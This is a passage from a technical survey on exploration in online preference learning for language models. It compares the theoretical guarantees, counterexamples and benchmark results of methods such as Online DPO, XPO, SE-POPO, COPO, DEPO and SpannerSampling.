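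Drawing half of each batch from an optimal design computed before training can also remove the threshold, and two rounds are then enough. But this design has to control the uncertainty of every response to every prompt, which again requires enumerating the responses.

### When each theorem is informative

The results are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. The counterexample shows how long it can take to sample a response that the model almost never writes. The greedy-sampling bounds include that time in their constants and guarantee fast improvement afterward.

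The table compares how many rounds it takes for each result to become relevant. The last column shows when Wu and colleagues' bound first falls below T, the most an untrained base model could lose in T rounds. It assumes an eluder dimension of 10, a million candidate rewards and 95% confidence.

| β | Base probability of the good response in the counterexample | Rounds for which Online DPO can remain stuck | Rounds before the greedy bound is informative |
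|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 21,500 |
| 0.2 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 4.4 × 10^8 |
| 0.1 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 | 1.9 × 10^49 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | 134,000 | 1.8 × 10^93 |

At β = 1, the greedy bound becomes informative after a feasible number of comparisons, but the optimal policy then raises the probability of a response with reward 1 from 0.1% to only 0.27%. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. In that range, the greedy bound needs an infeasible number of comparisons to become informative, and the counterexample predicts a long delay only near the lower end. These figures assume rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward model with a wider range has the same effect as a smaller β.

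A huge constant in an upper bound does not show that learning is slow, because the loop may do far better than the bound guarantees if the base model often writes good answers. For a developer, the probability p that the base model writes a good response is more useful than either theorem, because the model must generate about 1/(2p) pairs before the first good response appears.

Real training also samples responses to many prompts. With 20,000 prompts and two responses to each, a kind of answer with probability 0.001 appears about 40 times. Whether those 40 appearances improve the model on the other prompts depends on how it generalises, which the two-response example leaves out.

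None of these papers' experiments settles which theorem better describes language models. Wu and colleagues simulated six actions with linear rewards and found that greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimism but converged at a similar rate. Kang simulated the same kind of problem with β between 1/3 and 1, and the loss on the top-ranked response was close to zero before round 100. The base model in Kang's simulation chose uniformly among the six actions, so each action appeared in about 31% of its pairs and a failure of coverage could hardly occur.

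Xie and colleagues compared Iterative DPO with XPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using β = 0.1. After three iterations, Iterative DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.1% to 27.3%, and XPO raised it to 29.4%. Passive exploration was therefore enough for a large improvement on chat prompts. Xie and colleagues say that results can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than the difference between the two methods. A more decisive experiment would use problems that the base model solves at a known, very low rate, such as once in 100,000 attempts, and count the labels each method needs before its first success.

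## Adding an exploration bonus to the training loss

A training loop that labels only its current model's responses finds good new ones only by chance. Reinforcement learning theory speeds up this search with a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to act as if the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data were true. The algorithm then either earns a high reward or gets feedback that counts against the hypothesis. LinUCB applies the principle to individual responses by adding a confidence width to each one's score, so it has to search all responses for the highest total. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, applies it to whole policies by adding a single term to the DPO loss.

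### Optimism as a lower probability

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current model and another, ỹ, from the base model, and an annotator picks the better one. The next model is the policy π that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ|x) + the DPO loss on all comparisons so far,

where the sum covers every base-model response drawn so far and α sets the strength of the exploration bonus. Minimising the new term lowers the probability of the base model's responses.

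The connection with optimism comes from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the normalising sum:

β log Z(x) = r(x,ỹ) − β log(π\*(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)).

The left-hand side is the highest KL-regularised reward that any policy can reach on the prompt. If a candidate π were the optimal policy, then for a given reward of ỹ, a lower probability of ỹ under π would imply a higher value for the left-hand side. An optimal policy would abandon the base model's usual answers only if much better ones existed, so the bonus favours policies that imply better answers exist. The DPO loss penalises policies whose implicit rewards contradict the labels.

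In the two-response example where Online DPO gets stuck, with β = 0.02, the base model and the optimal policy have the same DPO loss on a pair of dull responses. But the log-probability of the dull response is −0.002 under the base model and about −18.8 under the optimal policy. Any positive α therefore makes XPO switch to the optimal policy after one such pair, and almost every later pair contains both the good response and the dull one.

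Optimism can also be mistaken. Suppose the rare response has reward 0, below the dull one's 1/2. The dull response then wins 62% of the comparisons, and each comparison raises the mistaken policy's DPO loss by an average of 0.092 relative to the base model's. The bonus favours the mistaken policy by 18.8α per round, so XPO can correct the error only if α is below about 0.005. In the theory, α is proportional to β and shrinks as 1/√T.

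XPO deliberately moves probability onto responses that no annotator has seen, because annotators will judge them in the next round of labeling. In offline training, the same shift is the failure that χPO prevents.

### Why half of each pair comes from the base model

Let e(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y), the difference between a policy's implicit reward and the true reward. Xie and colleagues show that the shortfall J_β(π\*) − J_β(π) is exactly the sum of two quantities:

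- the average of β log π(y|x) − β log π\*(y|x) over responses from the base model
- the average of e(y) over responses from π, minus its average over responses from the base model.

The bonus controls the former by keeping log π low on base-model responses. The latter is the error in predicting the reward difference between a response from π and one from the base model. XPO measures this difference directly because each of its pairs contains one response from each. If both responses came from π, the labels would not compare either with the base-model responses on which the bonus acts. The proof also works if another fixed policy, or a mixture of all earlier policies, replaces the base model.

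### What the theorem requires and guarantees

The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and R_max, along with three further conditions:

- Realizability: the class of M policies contains the optimal policy π\*.
- Bounded density ratios: for every policy in the class and every response, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β.
- Exact optimisation: XPO finds the policy with the lowest loss in every round.

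With a suitable α and probability at least 1 − δ, the best of the policies that XPO produces then falls short of π\* by at most order

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(MT/δ) · log²T / T).

C_cov is the coverability coefficient of the policy class. With R_max = V_max = 1, C_cov = 2, and a million policies in the class, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 600,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms of T. The bound does not depend explicitly on β, so the figure is the same at β = 0.01, where the greedy-sampling bound needs about 10^93 rounds to become informative.

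Whether the number of responses matters depends on the coverability coefficient, C_cov. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. The best sampling distribution is proportional to these highest probabilities. C_cov is therefore at most M for a class of M policies, but if the class contains, for each of 10^1000 responses, a policy that always writes it, then C_cov is 10^1000. C_cov is small when the policies overlap heavily, but nobody can compute it for a real language model. Xie and colleagues also prove a more general version of the theorem that can exploit shared features. For the linear softmax class, Foster and colleagues give XPO's label count as order d²/ε², regardless of the number of responses.

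Solving for the number of labels squares the factor exp(2R_max). Raising both R_max and V_max from 1 to 5 increases the number of comparisons from 600,000 to about 10^14.

### The proof-of-concept experiment

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with Iterative DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each of the three iterations used 20,000 prompts with one pair of responses per prompt, or about 60,000 comparisons in all. Another model of the same size labeled the pairs. The table adds two benchmarks to the AlpacaEval 2 results, Arena-Hard (difficult chat prompts) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The last row shows a model from an earlier project that paired the best and worst of eight responses.

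| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, one iteration | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, one iteration | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| Iterative DPO, three iterations | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three iterations | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO with best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO starts slightly behind and finishes ahead, as one would expect if exploration hurts performance early and helps later. But on both chat benchmarks, the final gap is within the variation between random seeds. Choosing from eight samples does better than XPO on two of the three benchmarks, though it needs four times as many generated responses.

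The experiment also differs from the theorem's setting. It updated the model in three large batches, used gradient descent instead of exact minimisation and, according to Xie and colleagues, drew its pairs from the current model.

### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) called theirs value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) called theirs self-exploring language models (SELM). Both choose the reward function r that maximises

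log-likelihood of the comparisons + α · (highest KL-regularised reward achievable under r).

Adding a constant to every reward would raise this bonus without changing the likelihood. VPO prevents that by subtracting the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. According to Xie and colleagues, the label bound for VPO covers only linear contextual bandits and depends exponentially on the KL parameter, while the SELM paper proves no label bound. In code, both methods add the bonus to the DPO loss and train the policy by gradient descent, so they too find only an approximate maximum.

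*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that such bonuses can lead an algorithm to compare the wrong responses. In its example for VPO, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. The base model writes each with probability 1/3, and the calibration policy mostly writes the good one. With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only bad responses. The most optimistic reward function then gives the good response a reward of 0, because this lowers the calibration policy's average reward and so raises the bonus. It also gives at least one bad response the maximum reward, r_max.

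The next policy therefore writes the good response with probability below exp(−r_max/β). VPO draws both responses from this policy, so it keeps comparing the bad responses with each other. With probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls short by at least 1/2 until round exp(r_max/β)/2, which is about 11,000 for r_max = 1 and β = 0.1. The base model writes the good response a third of the time, so poor coverage cannot explain this failure.

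Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as using the base model as the calibration policy. Drawing the second response from the base model avoids the previous problem but creates another when rewards have a wide range. Suppose the base model nearly always writes a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards 10 and 8. Both beat the common response almost every time, so the labels do not show which of the two is better. The policy divides its probability equally between them and, at β = 0.1, loses about 0.93 per round.

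Li and Yan prove that, in this kind of example, if the rare responses are rare enough, a shortfall of at least 0.01 can persist for exp(r_max)/2 rounds with probability at least 1/64. Here that is about 11,000 rounds. The result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which already contains an exponential in the reward range. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound covers only about one round.

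Li and Yan's own algorithm uses the latest policy for calibration and compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses A, the reward range and log T, and by a factor that measures how far the base model departs from human preferences. The bound avoids the exponential in r_max/β, and Li and Yan conjecture that this requires the slightly worse dependence on T.

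For whole responses, however, the bound is vacuous because it is polynomial in A. One of its terms is r_max · A²√T, up to logarithms, but no algorithm can lose more than about r_max · T in T rounds. The bound is therefore informative only after about A⁴ rounds, which is 256 rounds for four responses and 10^4000 for 10^1000 responses. The analysis treats each response's reward as a separate unknown and counts how often the algorithm has compared each pair. In this setting, no algorithm can have a useful bound, by the needle-in-a-haystack argument.

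### Improving the opponent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also replace the fixed opponent, but they let responses share features. They start from the observation that comparisons become uninformative when one response is much better than the other. A response wins 99.3% of the time if its reward is 5 higher than its opponent's, and 99.8% of the time if it is 6 higher. Telling these two cases apart takes about 50 times as many comparisons as telling a difference of 0 from a difference of 1.

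The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages. In each stage, an inner loop called POPO compares the current model's responses with those of a fixed sampler. POPO's exploration bonus is the predicted probability that the model's response beats the sampler's, rather than a predicted reward. The resulting policy becomes the sampler for the next stage.

Suppose the base model's responses have reward 0, the best response has reward 10, and each stage finds a policy whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of the best response's. In the first stage, the best response wins almost every comparison, so the new policy wins about 95% and has a reward of about 2.9. The next stage uses that policy as the opponent and reaches a reward of 5.9, and the two after it reach 8.5 and 9.7. Reaching 9.7 with the original opponent would require measuring win rates to within 0.0016 percentage points. Since errors shrink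 as 1/√T, that would take about ten million times as many comparisons as one stage.

The theorem guarantees a policy within ε of the best unregularised reward after on the order of d · R_max^7 · log M / ε² comparisons, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. It assumes that the candidates include the true reward, that win probabilities are linear in d known features of each pair, that β shrinks faster than 1/√T, and that the best policy has a bounded KL divergence from the base model. An appendix extends the result beyond linear features. At R_max = 5, the factor R_max^7 is about 78,000, while the exponential factor in XPO's bound is 5 × 10^8. The total is still about a billion comparisons for d = 10, a million candidates and ε = 0.1.

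Computing the exact bonus requires fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their code drops the part of the bonus that needs these responses and keeps a term that, like XPO's, lowers the probability of the sampler's responses. They prove that this change adds an error of at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee covers the simplified bonus, though it still assumes exact optimisation. Both XPO and SE-POPO produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's, because lowering the probability of existing responses encourages longer ones.

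Their experiments are also relevant to XPO's choice of pairs. After three iterations of DPO, drawing both responses from the current model gave a win rate of 91.2%, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the initial model. The initial model's responses are useful for comparison when the current model no longer produces varied responses, but they become too easy to beat as training succeeds.

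### Bonuses based on past coverage

Unlike XPO and SE-POPO, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures which responses the data has covered, using the uncertainty width from LinUCB. For rewards that are linear in d features, it proves a regret bound of order d√T, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the norm of the weight vector. The theorem assumes that the policy exactly maximises the estimated reward plus the width.

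The practical algorithm, COPO, uses a bonus of 1/√(N + λ), where N counts how often a response appears in the data and λ is a small constant. This matches the width if every response has its own feature. But a model rarely writes the same text twice, so an exact count would almost always be zero. COPO therefore estimates N with a small "coin-flipping" network. Each time a response appears in the data, it gets a new list of random labels, each +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict them from the response's features. For a response that has appeared N times, the best prediction is the average of its N lists, and the square of each entry in that prediction is 1/N on average. Similar responses get similar predictions, so COPO does not treat a paraphrase of a familiar answer as entirely new.

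The theorem doesn't cover this network or the use of DPO's implicit reward in place of a linear one. After three iterations on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, COPO scored 26.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3% for SELM and 22.2% for online DPO. The gaps were smaller on Llama 3, where the three methods scored 35.5%, 34.7% and 33.2% respectively. COPO's Zephyr score had been 27.2% after two iterations and fell as responses grew longer, which Bai and colleagues suspect is because a longer response looks more novel.

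Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the two approaches in an algorithm called DEPO. They start from POPO's bonus and add a width to the predicted reward difference, which is larger when past comparisons have rarely covered the features of a pair. For linear rewards and M candidate reward functions that include the true one, they bound the total loss in win probability by order

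√T · log M + exp(O(S)) · d√T,

where S bounds the length of the weight vector. The exponential dependence on the scale of the rewards therefore returns.

A second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/v) + √d/v² if the features of the sampled pairs have an average squared component of at least v in every direction. This cannot improve the rate, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so v is at most 1/d and √(dT/v) is at least d√T.

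The code takes 512 features from a frozen language model and rescales the width so that a typical value is 0.02. It also replaces the average over fresh responses with a sum over stored ones. The width would move probability towards uncertain responses if they were fresh, but with stored responses it only rescales the gradient for each one. In the printed objective, a width of 0.02 changes that gradient by at most about 2%. The printed objective also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, possibly because of a misprint, whereas SE-POPO lowers it.

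Zhang and colleagues compared four methods after three iterations each. The first two columns give results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The other columns give the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on its first attempt. The Qwen model had trained on preferences for the program that passed more tests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Easy programming problems | Hard programming problems |
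|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 9.7 |

The bonuses give small but fairly consistent gains. The total gain is only 1.6 points on held-out prompts and 1.0 on hard programming problems, where exploration should be most valuable because correct answers are rare. DEPO's gains are also hard to attribute to its uncertainty estimate, since the width hardly affects the printed objective.

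### The normalising sum returns

All of these theorems assume that training finds the global optimum of its objective. For plain DPO with policies of the linear softmax form, this is a reasonable assumption. The log-probability of a response under such a policy is

log π_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β − log Z_θ(x).

DPO subtracts one log-probability from another, so the normalising sum Z_θ cancels. The remaining loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. XPO's bonus uses the log-probability of a single response, so Z_θ does not cancel. A language model can still compute log π(ỹ|x) one token at a time without summing over responses, but −log Z_θ is concave in θ, and minimising a concave function can produce many separate minima.

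Suppose a common response has feature 0 and two rare ones have features 1 and −1, each with base probability 0.001, and let β = 0.1 and θ lie between −1 and 1. Moving θ away from 0 in either direction shifts probability to one of the rare responses and lowers the bonus term. The term therefore has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and a peak at the base model, θ = 0, where its slope is zero. Its steepness is only about 0.02 at θ = 0.1 but reaches 9.6 at θ = 1. Gradient training thus gets its weakest signal at the start, when exploration is most needed. With ten features of this kind, each with its own pair of rare responses, there are 2^10 = 1,024 minima.

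In this example, the learner would soon find out from labels which rare responses were good. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β approaches zero. When β is well above R_max, the loss becomes convex, but the optimal policy stays so close to the base model that exploration matters little. They present XPO as progress because its loss works with ordinary gradient training, whereas earlier methods with this form of optimism required solving constrained problems that were not differentiable. They leave open whether any efficient procedure can minimise XPO's loss.

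### Why a better loss cannot close the gap

Foster and colleagues answer this question for linear softmax policies, and their result applies to every possible loss. They call an algorithm proper if it draws each response it submits for labelling from some policy π_θ in the class. The algorithm may use any rule to choose θ from all earlier feedback. Online DPO, XPO and VPO are proper, as is any other method that selects its next policy by minimising a loss over the class and then collects labels on responses sampled from that policy.

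Theorem 4.1 relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. This unproved but widely used conjecture holds that even algorithms with access to random numbers need exponential time to solve certain logic problems in the worst case. If it is true, no proper algorithm can achieve both of the following on every problem in the class:

- a number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ
- a running time and a number of model samples polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

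Here rewards differ by at most 1, each coordinate of θ lies between −1 and 1, and the algorithm may use the strong oracle, which samples from any π_θ on request. The time limit is long enough for the algorithm to draw good responses from the base model by chance, because the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β). XPO needs few enough labels that, if the conjecture holds, no efficient procedure can carry out its optimisation on every such problem.

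The proof encodes a logic problem called Max-k-DNF as an exploration problem. Each clause in Max-k-DNF requires k true-or-false variables to take particular values, and the task is to find an assignment of values that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Foster and colleagues build a prompt in which each response represents a clause. The response's features encode the values the clause requires, and the unknown θ\* encodes the best assignment. They add a "null" response with features of zero, which the base model writes almost all the time.

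In a simplified version with k = 20 and β = 0.1, a clause's features are +1/20 or −1/20 for each of its variables, and all the clauses together have base probability 0.0001. If θ encodes an assignment that satisfies every clause, each clause's weight grows by a factor of e^10, and π_θ outputs a clause 69% of the time. For a random assignment, it outputs one about 0.1% of the time. In the actual construction, this probability becomes too small for a polynomial number of labels to include a clause by chance.

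To get useful labels, a proper algorithm must therefore find a θ that satisfies many clauses, which is the hard problem. Labels on the null response don't help, because its reward is the same whatever θ\* is. The algorithm has time to draw many extra samples and may see clauses among them, but their features describe the problem without revealing its solution. A label on a clause would give information about the solution, but a proper algorithm cannot choose a clause from its samples and submit it for labeling.

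This worst-case result does not show that gradient training fails on the problems developers care about. The construction encodes a hard problem in the features of a single prompt, so, like the hidden-response example, it leaves out anything a model could learn from easier prompts. Gradient descent often finds good solutions for neural networks even though training them is intractable in general. The theorem also leaves open whether an imperfectly minimised bonus works better than no bonus, which is the comparison tested in the experiments. It does not apply to systems that draw many responses before deciding which ones to label.

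## Searching at inference time among the base model's responses

Foster and colleagues designed SpannerSampling, a system of this kind, to draw many responses from the base model, inspect their features and request labels on only a few. The algorithm leaves the base model unchanged and learns a vector of d reward weights, which it uses to filter the base model's responses both during learning and when later answering prompts. Researchers call this extra sampling inference-time computation because it happens while a model writes responses, outside gradient training.

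### Labelling only what is new

The algorithm first collects a small set of labelled pairs. It works with differences between two responses because, under realizability, the difference in their rewards is linear in the difference in their features.

1. Draw two responses from the base model and subtract one's features from the other's to get a vector v.
2. Compute the width √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ summarises the pairs that already have labels, as in LinUCB.
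3. If the width is at most a threshold ν, discard the pair unlabelled and draw another, up to a fixed limit.
4. If the width exceeds ν, request a reward for both responses, add the pair to Σ and go to the next prompt.

In the rare-response example, two dull responses have the same features, so their width is zero and the algorithm discards them. The algorithm still draws about 1,000 responses before it finds the good one, but it uses only two labels. Online DPO would have requested a comparison for every pair it drew.

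However many pairs are drawn per prompt, at most about d/ν² are labelled, up to logarithms. This is because every labelled pair has a width above ν, and the lemma that limits how often LinUCB can be very uncertain bounds the number of such pairs. Drawing more pairs per prompt lowers the probability q that a pair of base-model responses still looks new. If one of the responses comes from π\* instead, that probability is at most C·q, where C is the coverage coefficient. With C = 957, keeping C·q near 1% takes about 96,000 pairs per prompt.

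### Ignoring uncertain reward estimates

The labelled pairs give rough estimates of the reward weights. The algorithm then refines them in a series of rounds.

1. Fit the weights θ by least squares to all reward differences so far.
2. Draw a comparison response y′ from the base model.
3. Score each response y as ⟨θ, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩ if the width of that feature difference is at most ν, and as zero otherwise.
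4. Draw y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(score/β).
5. Request rewards for y and y′ and add them to the data.

Step 3 is called truncation. Without it, a mistaken reward estimate could make sampling very slow. Suppose every response to some prompt has reward 0, so the optimal policy is the base model and C is 1. If the fit gives a reward of 1 to an untested response with base probability one in a million, the policy built from that fit has a coverage coefficient of 21,552 at β = 0.1. The algorithm would need that many draws per response because of one wrong estimate, which truncation sets to zero.

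The threshold ν is small enough that, with high probability, every score that remains after truncation is within β of the true reward difference. Each weight exp(score/β) is then off by a factor of at most e, and the normalising sum by a similar factor. For most prompts, the ratio between the truncated policy and the base model therefore stays within a constant multiple of C, even while θ is still inaccurate.

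XPO moves probability towards untested responses. SpannerSampling can be more cautious because it has already searched the base model's responses for new directions.

### What learning costs

To reach a KL-regularised shortfall of at most ε, SpannerSampling needs a number of labels of order

d² · R_max² / (β · min(ε, β)), up to logarithms.

Collecting new pairs contributes d²R_max²/β² to the label count, because 1/ν² is of order dR_max²/β². The later rounds contribute d²R_max²/(βε). Neither term depends on the coverage coefficient or the number of responses. With 10 features, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 labels. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises this to 100,000, compared with a million under the rate d²/ε² that Foster and colleagues attribute to XPO. If the feedback is comparisons instead of scores, the label count is multiplied by exp(R_max), which is 2.7 for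 R_max = 1 and 148 for R_max = 5.

The number of base-model responses is of order

C · (R_max²/β²) · (number of labels)².

For C = 957 and 10,000 labels, this is about 10^13 responses. The theorem also requires roughly a million prompts, because many prompts yield no new pair. The earlier lower bound shows that the dependence on C is unavoidable. The other factors may be much larger than necessary, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis or algorithm could reduce them.

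### A thousand draws for one response

Step 4 requires a sample from a reweighted distribution over all responses. The algorithm gets one by rejection sampling. It estimates the normalising sum Z from a batch of base-model responses, then draws fresh responses one at a time and accepts each with probability

exp(score/β) / (Z · M),

where M must be at least as large as the highest ratio between the target policy and the base model. On average, one draw in M succeeds.

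In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is 22,026 and Z is 23.0. If M equals the coverage coefficient of 957, the algorithm always accepts the good response when it is drawn and accepts a dull one with probability about 1 in 22,000. It needs 957 draws on average to accept a response, and that response is the good one 96% of the time, as under π\*.

The next table varies M and assumes an exact value of Z. If the formula gives a probability above one, the algorithm simply accepts.

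| M | Chance of accepting the good response when it appears | Average draws per accepted response | Share of accepted responses that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 697 | 70% |
| 957 | 100% | 957 | 96% |
| 3,826 | 25% | 3,826 | 96% |
| 56,500 | 1.7% | 56,500 | 96% |

The last row uses the theorem's setting, M = 8e²C, which leaves room for errors in the scores and in Z. Estimating Z reliably at that setting takes another 2.4 million draws if the sampler is allowed to fail once in 10,000 uses. Someone using the algorithm in practice would choose a smaller M, but they would have to guess, because the algorithm takes C as an input and nobody knows C in advance. The first row shows the result of guessing too low.

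SpannerSampling returns the base model together with reward weights and the rejection sampler, so every answer after training requires the same kind of search. With the ideal M, one answer of 200 tokens takes about 191,000 tokens of generation, whereas a model trained with DPO writes its answer in one draw. A million user requests take about a billion base-model responses. That much computation could be worthwhile for a hard proof, but hardly for everyday chat. A developer could train a model to imitate the accepted responses so that each answer again takes one draw, but the theorem does not cover errors in the imitation.

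### What changes when the network learns new features

The guarantee requires a fixed feature map φ, a true reward whose differences are linear in those features, and a base model that covers good answers. If the base model produces a good answer with probability one in a billion, the bound on the number of labels still holds, but finding that answer takes about a billion draws.

Fixed features describe a network in which only the last layer learns. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning larger networks behaves in nearly this way. Even then, the formula gives a discouraging 1.7 billion labels at a realistic size of 4,096 features, with β = ε = 0.1.

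If the features change during training, the test for new pairs becomes unreliable. Suppose the network initially gives two responses the same features, so the algorithm discards the pair. The network may later learn to tell them apart, but the data contains no label on the difference. The algorithm could store discarded pairs and test them again after every update, but the limit of d/ν² labelled pairs would no longer apply, because a direction that was once covered can become uncovered. With changing features, fitting the reward would also no longer be a least-squares problem with a single best solution.

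Foster and colleagues expect the method to extend fairly easily to classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but they do not know how to handle realistic transformers. They think the general idea of using extra samples to find representative responses should still work with a different definition of "representative".

### Choosing one token at a time

Rejecting whole responses is wasteful, because a response may already be hopeless after a few words. A language model's vocabulary is short enough to list, so a sampler could try to correct each token as the model writes it. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the exact rule for the KL-regularised optimum:

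π\*(next token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(next token | prefix) · V(prefix + next token).

The value V of a prefix is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions of it. Multiplying by V favours tokens that can still lead to high-reward completions.

Computing V exactly is the hard part, because V is an average over every possible continuation. For an empty prefix, V equals the normalising sum Z(x), and there are 10^500 possible prefixes of 100 tokens, so a practical system has to learn V from examples.

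Exact values would greatly reduce the number of draws. The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that π\* and π_ref give to a single next token. Suppose π_ref chooses between two equally likely tokens at each position, and only one string of H tokens earns a reward. If β is small enough that π\* almost always writes this string, the ratio is about 2 at every position and about 2^H for the whole response. For H = 200, rejecting whole responses takes about 10^60 draws, while rejecting individual tokens takes about two draws per position, or 400 in all.

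A gap that large requires a very small β. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the sequence-level coefficient is at most exp(1/β), so it can reach 2^200 only if β is below about 0.007. At β = 0.1, it is at most about 22,026 for responses of any length. The saving is still substantial. If the good response in the rare-response example has 200 tokens and the base model gives each the same probability, 0.966, then no token-level ratio exceeds 1.035. A sampler with exact values would draw about 207 tokens instead of 191,000.

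### A linear reward without a linear token policy

Learning V raises a representation problem. Even when the reward is linear in features of the whole response, there may be no token-by-token policy with linear weights that comes close to the optimum. Foster and colleagues prove this with an example in which each response has two tokens, each A or B, the base model chooses both at random, and β is 1.

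Tokens A and B have the same features at the first position, and each receives a reward of 5.7. At the second position, the response BA has one feature vector and receives another 5.7, while the other three responses share a different feature vector and receive no further reward. Each token's reward is linear in its features, and π\* generates BA 99% of the time.

A linear token-level policy must give A and B the same probability as first tokens, because their features are identical. It therefore generates BA at most half the time, whatever weights it uses. The features describe the first token's immediate reward but not what that token makes possible later.

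SpannerSampling still works here because it scores finished responses. It joins the features from all positions into one vector, so H positions with d features each count as dH features. With d = 10, H = 200 and β = ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of labels rises from 10,000 to 400 million.

### Learning backwards from the last token

The multi-turn version of the algorithm, MTSS, assumes that the problem above does not arise and that some linear token-level policy is optimal. It keeps a set of informative prefixes for each position and repeats these steps.

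1. Starting at the last position and working back, take each stored prefix with its next token. Finish the response many times under the current policy for later positions.
2. Do the same with a fixed "anchor" token in place of the stored one.
3. Score each finished response by its reward minus β times the log-ratio between the current policy and the base model on the later tokens. The average difference between the two sets of scores estimates how much better the stored token is than the anchor.
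4. Fit the weights for that position to these differences, and truncate uncertain estimates as in SpannerSampling.
5. Generate new prefixes with the updated policies, try further tokens from the base model, and store the most uncertain prefix and token found at each position.

The algorithm returns the policy from a round in which even the most uncertain prefixes had small widths. The algorithm needs to restart generation from a stored prefix, which is easy with text because a language model can continue any prefix.

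Each fit depends on the policies for later positions, so errors could compound as the fitting moves back to the first token. The KL penalty prevents this because, near the optimum, an error of size e in the later estimates lowers the regularised value by only about e²/β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.001.

The number of labels MTSS needs is polynomial in d, H, 1/β, 1/ε and the length of the weight vectors. The amount of sampling it does is polynomial in the number of labels and the token-level coefficient, and the bound no longer includes the sequence-level coefficient. A step can also be a sentence or a lemma in a proof instead of a token, because the algorithm samples possible steps without listing them.

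However, the polynomials are too large to be practical. For d = 10, H = 200, weight vectors of length at most 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0025 (the largest error the theorem allows at this β), the stated settings require more than 10^27 scored continuations, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

Another approach does not use the base model. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) studies step-by-step decisions where each action leads to one known next state, as when a token extends a prefix. The algorithm finds a small set of policies whose features span what is reachable at each step, then plans using the estimated rewards. It is fully efficient when the actions at each step can be listed, as the tokens in a vocabulary can. If each action is a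 sentence, it again needs an optimisation oracle.

Mhammedi and colleagues remove the need for coverage by making a much stronger assumption about the features, called linear Bellman completeness. When the next action is chosen to maximise any linear function of the features at one step, the resulting maximum must be a linear function of the features one step earlier. The two-token example violates this condition because A and B have the same features, but the best second token adds 5.7 after B and nothing after A.

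### When the values are only approximate

Sampling token by token can accumulate the errors in a learned value function. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model chooses among *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response earns a reward only if it avoids *c*. The correct sampler produces *a* and *b* equally often. If the learned values overrate every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, token-level sampling produces *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 200 tokens, the expected number of *a*'s rises from 100 to 105, which is less than one standard deviation. Over 10,000 tokens, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, which is nearly five standard deviations, so the two distributions barely overlap.

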